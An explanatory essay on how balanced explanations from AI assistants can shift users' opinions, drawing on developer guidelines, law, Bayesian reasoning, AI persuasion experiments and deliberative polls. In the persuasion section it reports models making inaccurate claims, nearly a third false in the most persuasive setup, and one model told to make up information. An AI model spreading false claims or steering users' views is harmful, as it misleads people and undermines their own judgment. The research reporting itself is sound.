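# How balanced explanations from AI assistants can shift users' opinions and values

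## What counts as a balanced answer and what developers say they intend

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often have to explain matters on which people disagree. They commonly reply with a balanced explanation, which sets out the main opposing positions without arguing for one of them. Such an answer can still change readers' opinions. If thousands of people read similar answers and most of them shift their views in the same direction, the assistant has influenced opinion without taking a side.

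People seem to want explanations from an assistant much more often than advice. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, during one week. About 5.75% of US conversations in the consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, while about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. The larger figure includes people following the news or looking up a government service, so it overstates how often people ask about contested questions, but the gap is still very wide.

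A user might ask an assistant for both sides of assisted dying, in which a doctor supplies or gives a lethal drug to a patient who requests it. The assistant gives the case for legalisation in one paragraph and the case against in another of the same length. The case for legalisation is that competent adults should decide how their own lives end, and that palliative care cannot relieve all suffering. The case against is that sick, disabled or poor people may feel pressure to choose death, and that a law for a narrow group may widen, as in Canada, which in 2021 dropped its requirement that natural death be reasonably foreseeable. The assistant then briefly describes the law in Oregon, where the patient must be an adult with six months or less to live, two doctors must confirm this, and patients take the drug themselves.

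Suppose that most people who ask this question had imagined a much looser procedure and had already heard the arguments about pressure on patients and widening eligibility. For them, only the list of safeguards is new. Some of them worry less about abuse after reading it, so average opinion shifts towards legalisation, even though every sentence was accurate and the answer presented both sides. The same text could move the average the other way among readers who knew Oregon's rules but had never heard about Canada.

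### Four meanings of balance

People who call an answer balanced may be using any of four standards, and the answer on assisted dying meets only some of them.

Equal space is the easiest kind of balance to check. Each side gets the same number of words or arguments, written with the same care, as in the two paragraphs on assisted dying. Anthropic's notion of "political even-handedness" is similar in that the model should treat competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement (Fortune, 2025).

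Giving both sides equal space is misleading when one side of a factual dispute has much better evidence. Suppose the user goes on to ask why patients in Oregon request the drug. In the state's annual reports, doctors have long recorded loss of autonomy as a concern for these patients much more often than pain. An answer that gave each explanation one paragraph would create the false impression that the two are equally well supported. A fair writer gives each explanation space in proportion to the evidence for it. That standard helps little with the question behind the policy, however, because no data can settle how much a person's own choice should count against the protection of people who might feel pressured.

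For value questions of this kind, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose equal approval. People on each side of an issue rate an answer, and the ratings give two scores between 0 and 1, s₁ and s₂. Now consider all the answers an assistant could give. Strike out every answer that could be swapped for one that raises the approval of one side and costs the other side nothing. The answers left over form what economists call the Pareto frontier, and the neutral answer y* is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides:

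y* = the answer y on the frontier that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

Stray and colleagues call this point "maximum equal approval". Approval must be equal on both sides and as high as possible. A refusal to discuss assisted dying might score 0.2 with both supporters and opponents. An answer that scores 0.7 with each group is better for everyone, so the refusal is not on the frontier. The definition does not require an answer to cover as many views as possible, since an extra view can lower approval among people who reject it, and a longer answer is harder to read. On this account, approval matters because the purpose of neutrality is to let people on both sides keep trusting the same source.

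Answers that give both sides equal space often get equal approval from both. Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 divisive issues, and the type that most often came out as neutral was a plain one, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on trade-offs. But an answer can give equal space without getting equal approval. The answer above leaves out the argument, held by many opponents of assisted dying, that human life is sacred and nobody may end it on purpose. Opponents could see that both sides got the same number of words and still feel that the assistant had presented only the weaker half of their case.

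Equal effect is a different kind of standard because it concerns readers' views after they read the answer. An answer meets it when the average view is the same as it would have been without the answer. The answer on assisted dying fails, and approval ratings would not reveal this, since a reader can approve of a text that changed her mind. To fix it, the assistant would have to leave out Oregon's safeguards or add objections until the average stopped moving, which would sacrifice either accurate information or equal space. It would also need a different text for each readership. An answer so vague that nobody learned anything would pass. The standard also misses cases where supporters and opponents move further apart, because the average can stay the same.

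### Net influence and its units

Equal effect needs a measure of effect. The net influence of an assistant is the average change in users' views that it causes, compared with what their views would have been under a stated alternative:

net influence = mean view after using the assistant − mean view under the comparison condition

The comparison condition is that alternative, which might be no reading at all, a web search, an encyclopedia article or a chat about something else. The choice can change the result a good deal. For example, a researcher might randomly divide people into three groups and then ask them to rate their support for legal assisted dying from 0 to 100. If those who used the assistant average 66, those who read an encyclopedia article average 65 and those who chatted about holidays average 62, the assistant's net influence is +4 against the holiday chat and +1 against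 the encyclopedia. Both numbers are right, but most of the four points came from learning about the subject, and people would have moved nearly as far with a different source.

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans, assigned about three-quarters of them to discuss a policy topic with one of six AI models, and had the rest talk with a model about travel. The comparison group also used a chatbot because half of the twelve policy topics were about how chatbots should behave, and people might change their minds on those simply by using one.

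Net influence is also easy to confuse with how much individual answers move. Hewitt and colleagues found that participants' ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 changed by an average of 0.94 points for US political issues and 1.30 points for questions about AI policy. These averages count movement in both directions. If one person goes up a point and another goes down a point, the average movement is 1 and the net change is 0. Some of the movement would also happen anyway, because people who answer the same question twice rarely give the same number.

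Researchers report such results in points on the answer scale or as an effect size, d. To calculate d, they divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. If the groups differ by 4 points and the standard deviation is 25, d is 0.16. By convention, 0.2 counts as small. Dividing by the standard deviation lets readers compare studies that used different scales, but it also means that the same 4-point difference produces a larger d among people who already agreed more closely with one another.

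Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. If public support for a law goes from 50% to 53%, it has risen by 3 percentage points. Researchers often also use the term for points on a scale from 0 to 100, but the two are not interchangeable, because the average on such a scale can rise by 3 points without anyone switching from opposition to support.

### What changes, and by what means

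A "view" can be a factual belief, an attitude or a value, and one can change without the others. The user who learns that Oregon requires a short prognosis has changed a factual belief. If she now favours legalisation more, her attitude has also changed, since an attitude is how far a person favours or opposes something. A value is a more general and longer-lasting standard by which she judges many questions, such as the weight she gives to personal choice when it conflicts with the protection of life. Her attitude to assisted dying can change a lot while that value stays the same, because she has revised only her estimate of how often the law would go wrong. Most studies measure attitudes to single policies, so they provide little direct evidence about values.

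An answer may also leave a reader much less sure of their position, or surer, without moving them on the scale. A survey that measures only position will not record this change.

The means of influence matter as well as the amount. Persuasion is an attempt to change someone's mind and can be respectable, while manipulation is influence that gets around a person's reasoning. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, treats evidence, demonstrations and well-reasoned arguments as legitimate means, along with appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It treats bribes and techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses as illegitimate. As a rule of thumb, it says something is probably wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or expects the person to be upset on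 finding out.

The answer on assisted dying gives facts and reasons that the reader can inspect and makes no attempt to change the reader's mind, so it is neither manipulation nor persuasion. That makes its influence hard to classify. Hewitt and colleagues count a change of view as plausibly beneficial when it comes from learning the details of a complex policy. But they also list political bias as a separate danger from deception and from influence unconnected to the truth, because a widely used assistant could shift the balance of support between parties. Such a shift could be a concern even if every conversation behind it was honest.

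### What developers have written down

Developers have written down what they intend for such answers in varying detail. A rule may govern an answer's content, the intent behind it or its effects on users. In the assisted-dying case, the content is fair and nobody intended to change anyone's views, so the answer could break only a rule about effects.

Anthropic's constitution contains all three sorts. On content, Askell and colleagues want Claude to err on the side of balanced information about political questions, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and to make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks. They also want it to give several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to be factually accurate even on sensitive topics. Together, these amount to roughly equal space for values and proportionate space for facts. They want people across the political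 spectrum to rightly see Claude as fair, and they don't want Claude to volunteer political opinions. Guidance that appears in *Constitutional adapters* (2026) uses abortion as an example. Claude may discuss the arguments, but by default it keeps its own opinion to itself out of "professional reticence". All of this is a default that a company building a product on Claude can switch off, for instance in an app for debate practice.

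The constitution's rules on honesty are more about intent and method. They forbid manipulation and any attempt to create a false impression, including by selective emphasis. Askell and colleagues also treat a deliberately vague answer, given to avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty, which rules out vagueness as an easy way to avoid influencing users.

Askell and colleagues write that Claude talks with a great many people at once, so nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They want Claude to help people reason and weigh evidence well, and to avoid both excessive dependence on AI and "a homogenization of views". Elsewhere they suggest imagining 1,000 different users who all send the same message, which makes choosing a reply more like setting a policy. They introduce this exercise for risky requests, such as a question about which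 household chemicals are dangerous to mix, but it fits the question about assisted dying equally well. The passage on scale doesn't specify how to measure the effect on users' views or how much effect is acceptable. It is mainly about Claude pushing its own views. When users' views shift because they learn facts they had lacked, Claude isn't pushing, and only the remark on homogenization might apply.

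OpenAI sets out its intentions for its GPT models in the Model Spec. The first version, from 2024, included a default titled "Don't try to change anyone's mind". By 2025 the emphasis had moved to motive, and the assistant was never to steer the user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own" (quoted in Finke and Casper, 2026, *Corporate Loyalty*). The quoted passage lists selective emphasis, omitting viewpoints and refusing to engage with controversial topics as possible forms of steering, so the rule about motive also affects what answers contain. An objective point of view was also a default, which users could override. OpenAI described the purpose as helping users make their own best decisions.

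OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. One passage in that comparison warns against a model that privately decides what a person "really" wants, or what future society should choose. The model may raise relevant information and overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but the user decides. By that test, the reader who becomes more favourable to legalisation after learning how Oregon's law works has exercised her agency, and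 her change of view is not a fault in the answer.

Other developers say less about what they intend. Finke and Casper quote the web page for Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, which advertises a "truth-seeking AI assistant". As a standard, this slogan concerns content and is closest to proportion to the evidence, but it gives no guidance on questions of values. They also quote the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which holds that the technology is neutral and that the risks come from how people apply it. Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, has its own evaluation of political neutrality. Stray and colleagues complain that the methods behind all three evaluations are opaque and that none rigorously defines "balance", "bias" or "neutral". They list no evaluation from Google.

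### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than most of these texts to regulating effects, but only within narrow limits. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. A developer can therefore break the rule without meaning to distort anyone's behaviour. The technique must also appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The second of these requirements is a legal version of an experiment's comparison condition. But effects count only where the system uses a forbidden technique. A balanced explanation uses none, and it normally improves the reader's ability to decide.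 The article also covers only behaviour and decisions, so a change of attitude that leads to no decision falls outside it.

In the United States, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* in July 2025. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy, objectivity and openness about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them. In practice the order also affects models sold to the public, because companies tend to sell the same models to both markets, and Stray and colleagues report that developers responded by tuning their models against neutrality evaluations. The order covers the content of answers and the developer's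 intent, but it has no test for effects on users' opinions. An accurate answer on assisted dying that moved most of its readers in one direction would comply, as long as nobody had built in the lean on purpose.

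## How new information changes opinions without an intent to persuade

In the assisted-dying example, average opinion shifted because the list of safeguards was the only part of the answer new to most readers. Arguments, too, change someone's mind only if she has not yet taken them into account. When one side's arguments are better known, the other side therefore gains more from an answer that treats both sides equally.

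### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an idea of how large this effect can be. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. A ratio of 3 means the evidence is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Equally strong evidence against the claim divides the odds that it is true by 3.

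Suppose every user starts out 60% confident that legalising assisted dying is the better policy, which makes their odds 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. The assistant gives one argument for legalisation and one against. For a user who hasn't heard them before, the first multiplies the odds by 3 and the second divides them by 3. A user who knew neither argument therefore stays at 60%, since 1.5 × 3 ÷ 3 = 1.5, and a user who already knew both has no reason to change her mind. Now suppose that 70% of users already knew only the argument for legalisation, and the other 30% knew only the argument against.

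| Argument users already knew | Share of users | New argument | Odds afterwards | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 70% | Against | 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5 | 33% |
| Against | 30% | For | 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 | 82% |

Average confidence falls from 60% to about 48% (0.7 × 33.3 + 0.3 × 81.8 = 47.9). Compared with reading nothing, the assistant's net influence is −12 points, even though it gave opponents no advantage in space or strength of argument. The two groups, which both started at 60%, end up almost 50 points apart.

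The shift would nearly disappear if half the users already knew each argument. The average would still fall from 60% to about 58%, because the argument against takes off 27 points and the argument for adds only 22. The average would stay at 60% only if 45% of users already knew the argument for, which an assistant cannot arrange.

The example leaves out a lot. Likelihood ratios apply to claims that are true or false, but which policy on assisted dying is better depends partly on values. For that part, the figure of 3 only roughly measures how far a reason moves someone. The example also assumes that people make no allowance for arguments they haven't heard yet. A supporter who assumes opponents have a decent case has already lowered her confidence, so reading that case will move her less.

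Arguments also do not always add up as the formula implies, with each point in favour raising the odds a little. *The paradox of argument strength* reports experiments on topics such as railway construction and full-body health checks, in which a strong argument persuaded people less when a clearly weak one accompanied it. Readers seemed to average the arguments rather than add them. An assistant that adds weak arguments to one side to match the other's length could therefore make that side less persuasive.

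### Persuasive arguments theory

Psychologists worked out a version of this idea in the 1970s to explain group polarization, the tendency of a group that leans one way to lean further that way after a discussion. According to the persuasive arguments theory of Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur, each member of a group knows only some of the arguments on an issue. If the group leans towards yes, most of the arguments its members can offer favour yes, and each member hears some of them for the first time. The group then shifts further towards yes. If everyone already knows the same arguments, discussion changes little. *Knowledge through social networks* points out that such a shift may be rational, since people are responding to information they lacked.

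Vinokur and Burnstein (1978), in *Novel argumentation and attitude change*, tested how novelty affects persuasion using choice dilemmas, questions often used in research on polarization. People found arguments that were both valid and novel more persuasive than arguments that were only one or the other. When people then read sets of valid arguments, their attitudes moved towards the side supported by the novel arguments rather than the familiar ones. This resembles reading a balanced explanation, because the participants read the arguments without discussing them.

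The theory also predicts when people's opinions will converge. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments with 455 undergraduates, in which each discussion group contained two opposing camps. If people mainly follow those they agree with, discussion should widen the gap between the camps, but if they exchange arguments, the gap should narrow because each camp knows things that the other doesn't. The gap narrowed a great deal, though less on popular topics, where people had presumably heard most of the arguments before. By the same reasoning, an assistant should move opinion less on abortion than on a planning law that few of its users have thought about.

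In most studies, researchers can only estimate which arguments people already know. *Differentiation without Distancing* describes an experiment that avoids this problem. Participants decided where to build a leisure centre between two fictional towns. Because nobody knew anything about the towns, the researchers could give each person three arguments and know that participants had no others. Groups could split into opposing camps just by exchanging arguments, without anyone trying to differ from people they disliked.

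The psychologists Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron argued in 1977 that novelty was only part of the explanation. They thought people also shift because they compare themselves with the rest of the group, and that arguments merely make those shifts easier. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* replies that comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for polarization. A later finding is harder to explain by novelty. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members stated their views and found that repetition alone, which supplies no new information, made those views more extreme, especially when members repeated one another's arguments. Repetition could matter in a long chat where a user keeps restating her position. But someone who reads a single answer has no group to compare herself with and repeats nothing, so novelty remains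 the more plausible explanation there.

During the 2020 US presidential campaign, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla showed 291 messages to samples totalling 113,742 people. Voters were easier to persuade with information about candidates they knew less about, and more informative messages were more persuasive, according to the abstract in Democracy Chronicles' *voters can be persuaded to switch candidate support with new info*. Specific information about Joe Biden was especially effective, according to the Niskanen Center's *when information about candidates persuades voters*. Biden was running against a sitting president, whom most voters probably already knew enough about.

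AI models can supply arguments that people would otherwise not encounter, though the effect was modest in the one direct measurement. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), groups without the bot came up with 15.4 distinct arguments on average. Groups in which the bot appeared openly as an AI moderator came up with 8% more, and their members reported encountering more arguments that were new to them.

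### Informing instead of persuading

None of this shows that an AI model can change minds when it isn't trying to. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) came closest to testing that in *Just the Facts*. They wanted to know why conversations with AI had reduced belief in conspiracy theories in earlier experiments. The cause might be the evidence the model gives, people's trust in a seemingly neutral machine, or the patient, friendly conversation. The reduction might also be an artifact of how those experiments measured belief.

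They ran two experiments with 2,193 US adults in total. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible and gave reasons for believing it. A model restated the theory in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis included only people who rated it at least 50. Most then had three rounds of chat with the model and rated the same sentence again. The first experiment, which used GPT-4 and had 1,290 participants, changed one feature of the original conversation at a time.

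| Condition | What happened | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The model argued against the theory with evidence | 10.9 |
| Just-the-Facts | The model had instructions to inform, with no mention of persuading | 11.6 |
| Concise | The model wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
| Adversarial | Participants expected a debate | 11.9 |
| Overt | Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
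| Abstracted Summary | The rated sentence left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Belief-First Rating | Participants rated the theory before setting out their evidence | 10.3 |
| No Facts | The model tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing the facts made a clear difference. In the No Facts condition, the model still said the theory was false, but its instructions ruled out counterevidence, alternative explanations and rational argument. It used stories, analogies and emotional appeals instead, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. Belief fell about a third as much as in the baseline. In the Just-the-Facts condition, the model gave roughly as much evidence as in the baseline but made far less effort to build rapport, and the effect was no smaller.

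However, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It was likely to detect only gaps of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the baseline effect. Just-the-Facts could plausibly have done anywhere from 3.7 points worse than the baseline to 4.9 points better. An intention to persuade may therefore add something, although the facts probably matter more.

The second experiment used GPT-5.2 and 903 participants. Unlike the first, it included a comparison condition in which people chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the baseline conversation and by 1.4 points after the unrelated one, so hardly any of the fall came from people drifting back towards the middle of the scale when they answered again. Belief fell by 11.8 points among participants who read a single message that addressed their reasons, with no chance to reply.

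One result does not fit the novelty account well. People who said they had often met counterarguments to their theory changed their views about as much as people who hadn't, though they should have changed less if only new arguments matter. But Costello and colleagues asked about counterarguments in general and did not check whether people knew the ones the model used. Someone may have argued about the moon landings many times without hearing that the Apollo flag hung from a horizontal rod. The result counts against the idea that general familiarity with a debate keeps people from changing their views, but it does not show whether familiarity with a particular argument does.

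### From conspiracy theories to questions of value

In the Just-the-Facts condition, the model was instructed to describe the main evidence, say why particular claims were true or false, and explain what this meant for the theory as a whole. These instructions called for information followed by a verdict, not a balanced explanation. A verdict is appropriate for most conspiracy theories, and because nearly all the evidence is against them, it is unsurprising that describing it lowers belief on average. On assisted dying, the relevant information supports both sides. The experiment therefore supports the claim that opinion can shift without an intent to persuade, but it doesn't show in which direction a two-sided answer will shift it.

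The conversations also contained little about values. Costello and colleagues classified 6.2% of the model's claims in the first experiment, and 1.7% in the second, as moral or political judgments. The finding should carry over best to the factual beliefs behind a value judgment, such as how often doctors in Oregon overlook pressure on a patient.

Some evidence suggests that arguments can change moral judgments when no facts are in dispute. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) used moral dilemmas, which stipulate the facts, and showed participants a video of ChatGPT generating counterarguments to their answers. Participants reversed more than 30% of their judgments. That is a large share, but the counterarguments were one-sided, and the experiment cannot show whether the same arguments would have worked as well coming from a person or a leaflet. It is also weak evidence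 about lasting values, since people may hold views about invented dilemmas loosely. The evidence that information changes attitudes by changing factual beliefs is much stronger than the evidence that it changes values.

### How much information, and how accurate

Information also seems to account for much of the change in people's opinions on ordinary political questions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Every model was set up to persuade, so the experiments can't show how a neutral answer affects opinions, but they help show which features of an answer make it persuasive.

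Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. The most effective was to provide plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also measured information density, the number of claims in each conversation that a fact-checker could verify. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3-point shift in opinion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions they tested, and for 75% among models that had received their final training from AI companies.

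These figures show an association, since an instruction to use more facts also changes other things about a reply. With only eight strategies to compare, the correlation of 0.76 between density and persuasion had a plausible range from 0.05 to 0.99. The number of facts may also matter less than their relevance. The shorter replies in *Just the Facts*, which responded to reasons that each participant had just written down, contained about eight fewer claims per conversation than the long ones. At 0.3 points per claim, they should have been about 2.5 points less persuasive, but they were slightly more persuasive.

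In the accepted version of the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues make the same connection with novelty that Broockman and Kalla made. They describe their results as consistent with a "quasi-Bayesian" process, in which people revise their views in response to substantive information. Participants' reports of how much they had learned showed the same pattern as the count of claims.

Some of what participants learned was wrong. Fact-checks rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall, but accuracy dropped when models tried to supply more facts. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78% under the other strategies to 62% under the information strategy. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell similarly in two separate studies, from 70% to 56% and from 82% to 72%. Nearly a third of claims were inaccurate in the combination of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated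 to be the most persuasive.

The errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. After controlling for the total number of claims, they found that having more false ones did not increase persuasion. Errors and persuasion probably occur together because models pushed to produce many facts also produce more false ones. This is still a problem for developers, because a user who changes her mind after reading 20 facts may be relying on several false ones, and developers can't tell this from how far her opinion moved.

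### Attitudes and actions

People can change their attitudes without changing what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults and had models encourage them to sign real petitions on causes from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. Signing required a name and an email address. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

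After the conversation, participants reported how much they had learned. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, average reported learning correlated strongly with the effect on support for the petition (r = 0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation) but not significantly with the effect on signing it (r = −0.15). Instructions to provide information about the issue nearly tripled the effect on support, from 0.07 to 0.20 standard deviations, but made almost no difference to how many people signed. In the follow-up study, providing information was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 percentage points. A model that could combine all of them, including helping people plan when and how to act, had the largest effect, at 23.7 points.

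Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the effect on signing came mainly from people who had. This makes sense if supporters already knew the case for the petition and only needed encouragement to sign, whereas non-supporters had more to learn. The analysis was exploratory, and self-reported learning is an imperfect measure of actual learning, since people who change their minds may feel afterwards that they learned a lot. Even so, a balanced explanation, which informs people without urging them to act, seems more likely to change what they think of a policy than to get them to campaign for it.

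### The comparison with web search

If information is responsible for much of the shift, another good source of information should produce a similar one. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with search engines. In the study, 1,147 people in the UK each researched two topics chosen at random from climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and others used an ordinary search engine. Before and after, everyone rated true and false statements about all four topics, so the two topics a person hadn't researched provided a further comparison.

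Both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, by almost the same amount, and chatbot users took 6 to 10% less time. In a separate trial, instructing the chatbot to persuade users or to agree with them did not change the result. Taylor and Richey found similar results on US crime rates and vaccine safety in *AI chatbots and political learning*. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help from the internet, and about as much as people who used Google.

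After researching a topic, participants also agreed more with progressive political statements about it and less with conservative ones. The estimated shift was 0.23 on the scale of the statistical model, and the difference between using a chatbot and searching the web was 0.02. The chatbots therefore had a progressive net influence compared with no research, but almost none compared with a web search.

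Luettgau and colleagues did not establish why both tools moved people the same way. The facts that participants lacked may have happened to favour progressive positions on these four topics, as in the worked example. Websites and chatbots may also share a political lean, which is quite possible because the models were trained on text from the web. Either could explain the equal effects, so having the same effect as web search does not prove that an assistant is neutral.

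The match is also less exact than the paper's title implies. For factual knowledge, the difference between the two tools could plausibly be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences within ±0.05 as negligible, so this range extends well past their limit, and its upper end is half the size of the learning effect itself (0.26). Participants in the search group worked without AI, but search engines now commonly put an AI-written summary above their results, so a new version of the experiment would partly compare one AI answer with another.

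## What balanced briefings from people have done to opinions

Teachers, doctors and political scientists explained both sides of contested questions long before AI assistants existed, and researchers have measured how some of those explanations affected people's opinions. The best evidence comes from deliberative polls, university ethics classes and patient decision aids. It helps test the natural assumption that if an explanation is balanced enough, shifts in opposite directions will roughly cancel out.

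### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had time to consider it. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and then bring them together, usually for a long weekend. Participants read a briefing with the arguments for and against each proposal, discuss the proposals in small groups with a trained moderator, and agree on questions for panels of experts with opposing views. They don't have to reach a joint decision, and at the end each participant answers the same survey again in private.

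*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, an event that brought 526 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019. Participants received a briefing that experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan advisory committee had checked for balance and accuracy. They discussed 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13 and rated each one from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A comparison group of 844 voters answered the same questions without attending or seeing the briefing, and their views hardly changed.

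The analysis concentrates on 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties. These are some of the average ratings before and after the weekend:

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 |
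| Repeal the Affordable Care Act ("Obamacare") | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 |

Fishkin and colleagues emphasise that the two parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. But on 19 of the 26, average support rose among both Democrats and Republicans or fell among both, so their movements added up instead of cancelling out, although some of the shifts were tiny. In 14 of these cases, both parties moved towards the side that Democrats had favoured at the start, as they did on refugees. In the other five, all ambitious programmes such as the $15 minimum wage, they moved towards the Republican side. The count is weak evidence about deliberation in general, because the proposals were ones that politicians happened to be debating in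 2019 and several of them overlap. It does show that average opinion moved despite the careful balance.

Fishkin and colleagues considered the prediction that balanced arguments would produce no net change, but they expected a shift because partisans tend to form their views from their own side's arguments and so have more to learn from the other side's. This reasoning, also used in the worked example with Bayes' rule, explains why Republicans softened on refugees, but not why Democrats moved further from the Republican position at the same time. One possible reason is that many participants had relatives or acquaintances in the country illegally, and the discussions included their experiences, which no briefing could balance in advance.

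*Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports a result that fits the novelty account less well. The support people voiced during deliberation strongly predicted how their group's opinion shifted. The link was stronger when speakers justified their statements well, but no stronger when their arguments were new. This is a correlation, and speakers may have voiced support because their group was already moving that way. Still, it suggests that a well-justified familiar argument can matter as much as a new one.

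It is also unclear how much the briefing itself contributes. According to Fishkin and colleagues, in earlier polls that separated reading from discussion, people who only received the information changed their opinions little or not at all, so these results may not apply to someone who reads a single answer from an assistant. But the single message in Costello and colleagues' second experiment did change beliefs, perhaps because it responded to the reader's own reasons, whereas everyone at a deliberative poll gets the same briefing.

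Deliberation can also lead undecided people to take a side. Denmark held a deliberative poll in 2000 on joining the euro. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* reports that support rose from 45% to 56% and opposition from 37% to 43%, so the share on neither side fell from 18% to 1%. Support grew by 11 percentage points, but its lead over opposition grew by only 5. Reporting only the first figure would make the event look much more favourable to the euro than it was.

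### Whether deliberation leans one way

A shift in opinion in one poll could come from that poll's topics or briefing, so Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, looked at whether opinions shifted in a consistent direction across polls in several countries. They took 65 survey statements on which participants had significantly changed their views. Coders who didn't know the hypotheses rated how strongly each statement expressed each of five outlooks. The researchers then tested whether statements that expressed an outlook more strongly also gained more support.

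| Outlook | Correlation with change in support |
|---|---|
| Liberal rather than conservative | 0.02 |
| Cosmopolitan rather than nationalist | 0.21 |
| Egalitarian rather than hierarchical | 0.17 |
| Collectivist rather than individualist | 0.11 |
| Concerned with sustainability | −0.13 |

Participants became somewhat more cosmopolitan, meaning more inclined to see issues across national borders, but deliberation favoured neither liberals nor conservatives. Gastil and colleagues also report weaker evidence of egalitarian and collectivist shifts, with a p-value of 0.09 for each. But the collectivism correlation, 0.11 among 65 statements, should give a p-value nearer 0.2, so one of the collectivism figures is probably a misprint.

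The lean was strongest on statements about matters of fact, such as whether free trade creates jobs. Across these 25 statements, the correlation was 0.43 for cosmopolitanism and 0.53 for collectivism. Participants may therefore have changed their factual beliefs more than their values. An event built around discussing values might have produced a different pattern.

Gastil and colleagues stress how limited their sample was. They had no data on statements where opinion did not change. With 65 statements, they could detect only medium or large correlations, so they could easily have missed a small lean to the left or right. Their result is better evidence that a process can be neutral between parties while favouring certain values than it is evidence of neutrality between parties.

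### Objections to the polls

Critics on both sides have suspected organisers of wanting particular outcomes. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, whom Gastil and colleagues quote, sensed "a power grab by the articulate class". The economist Dean Baker, a critic from the left, called a series of American budget forums in 2010 a "propaganda exercise", citing their discussion materials and a prominent conservative funder.

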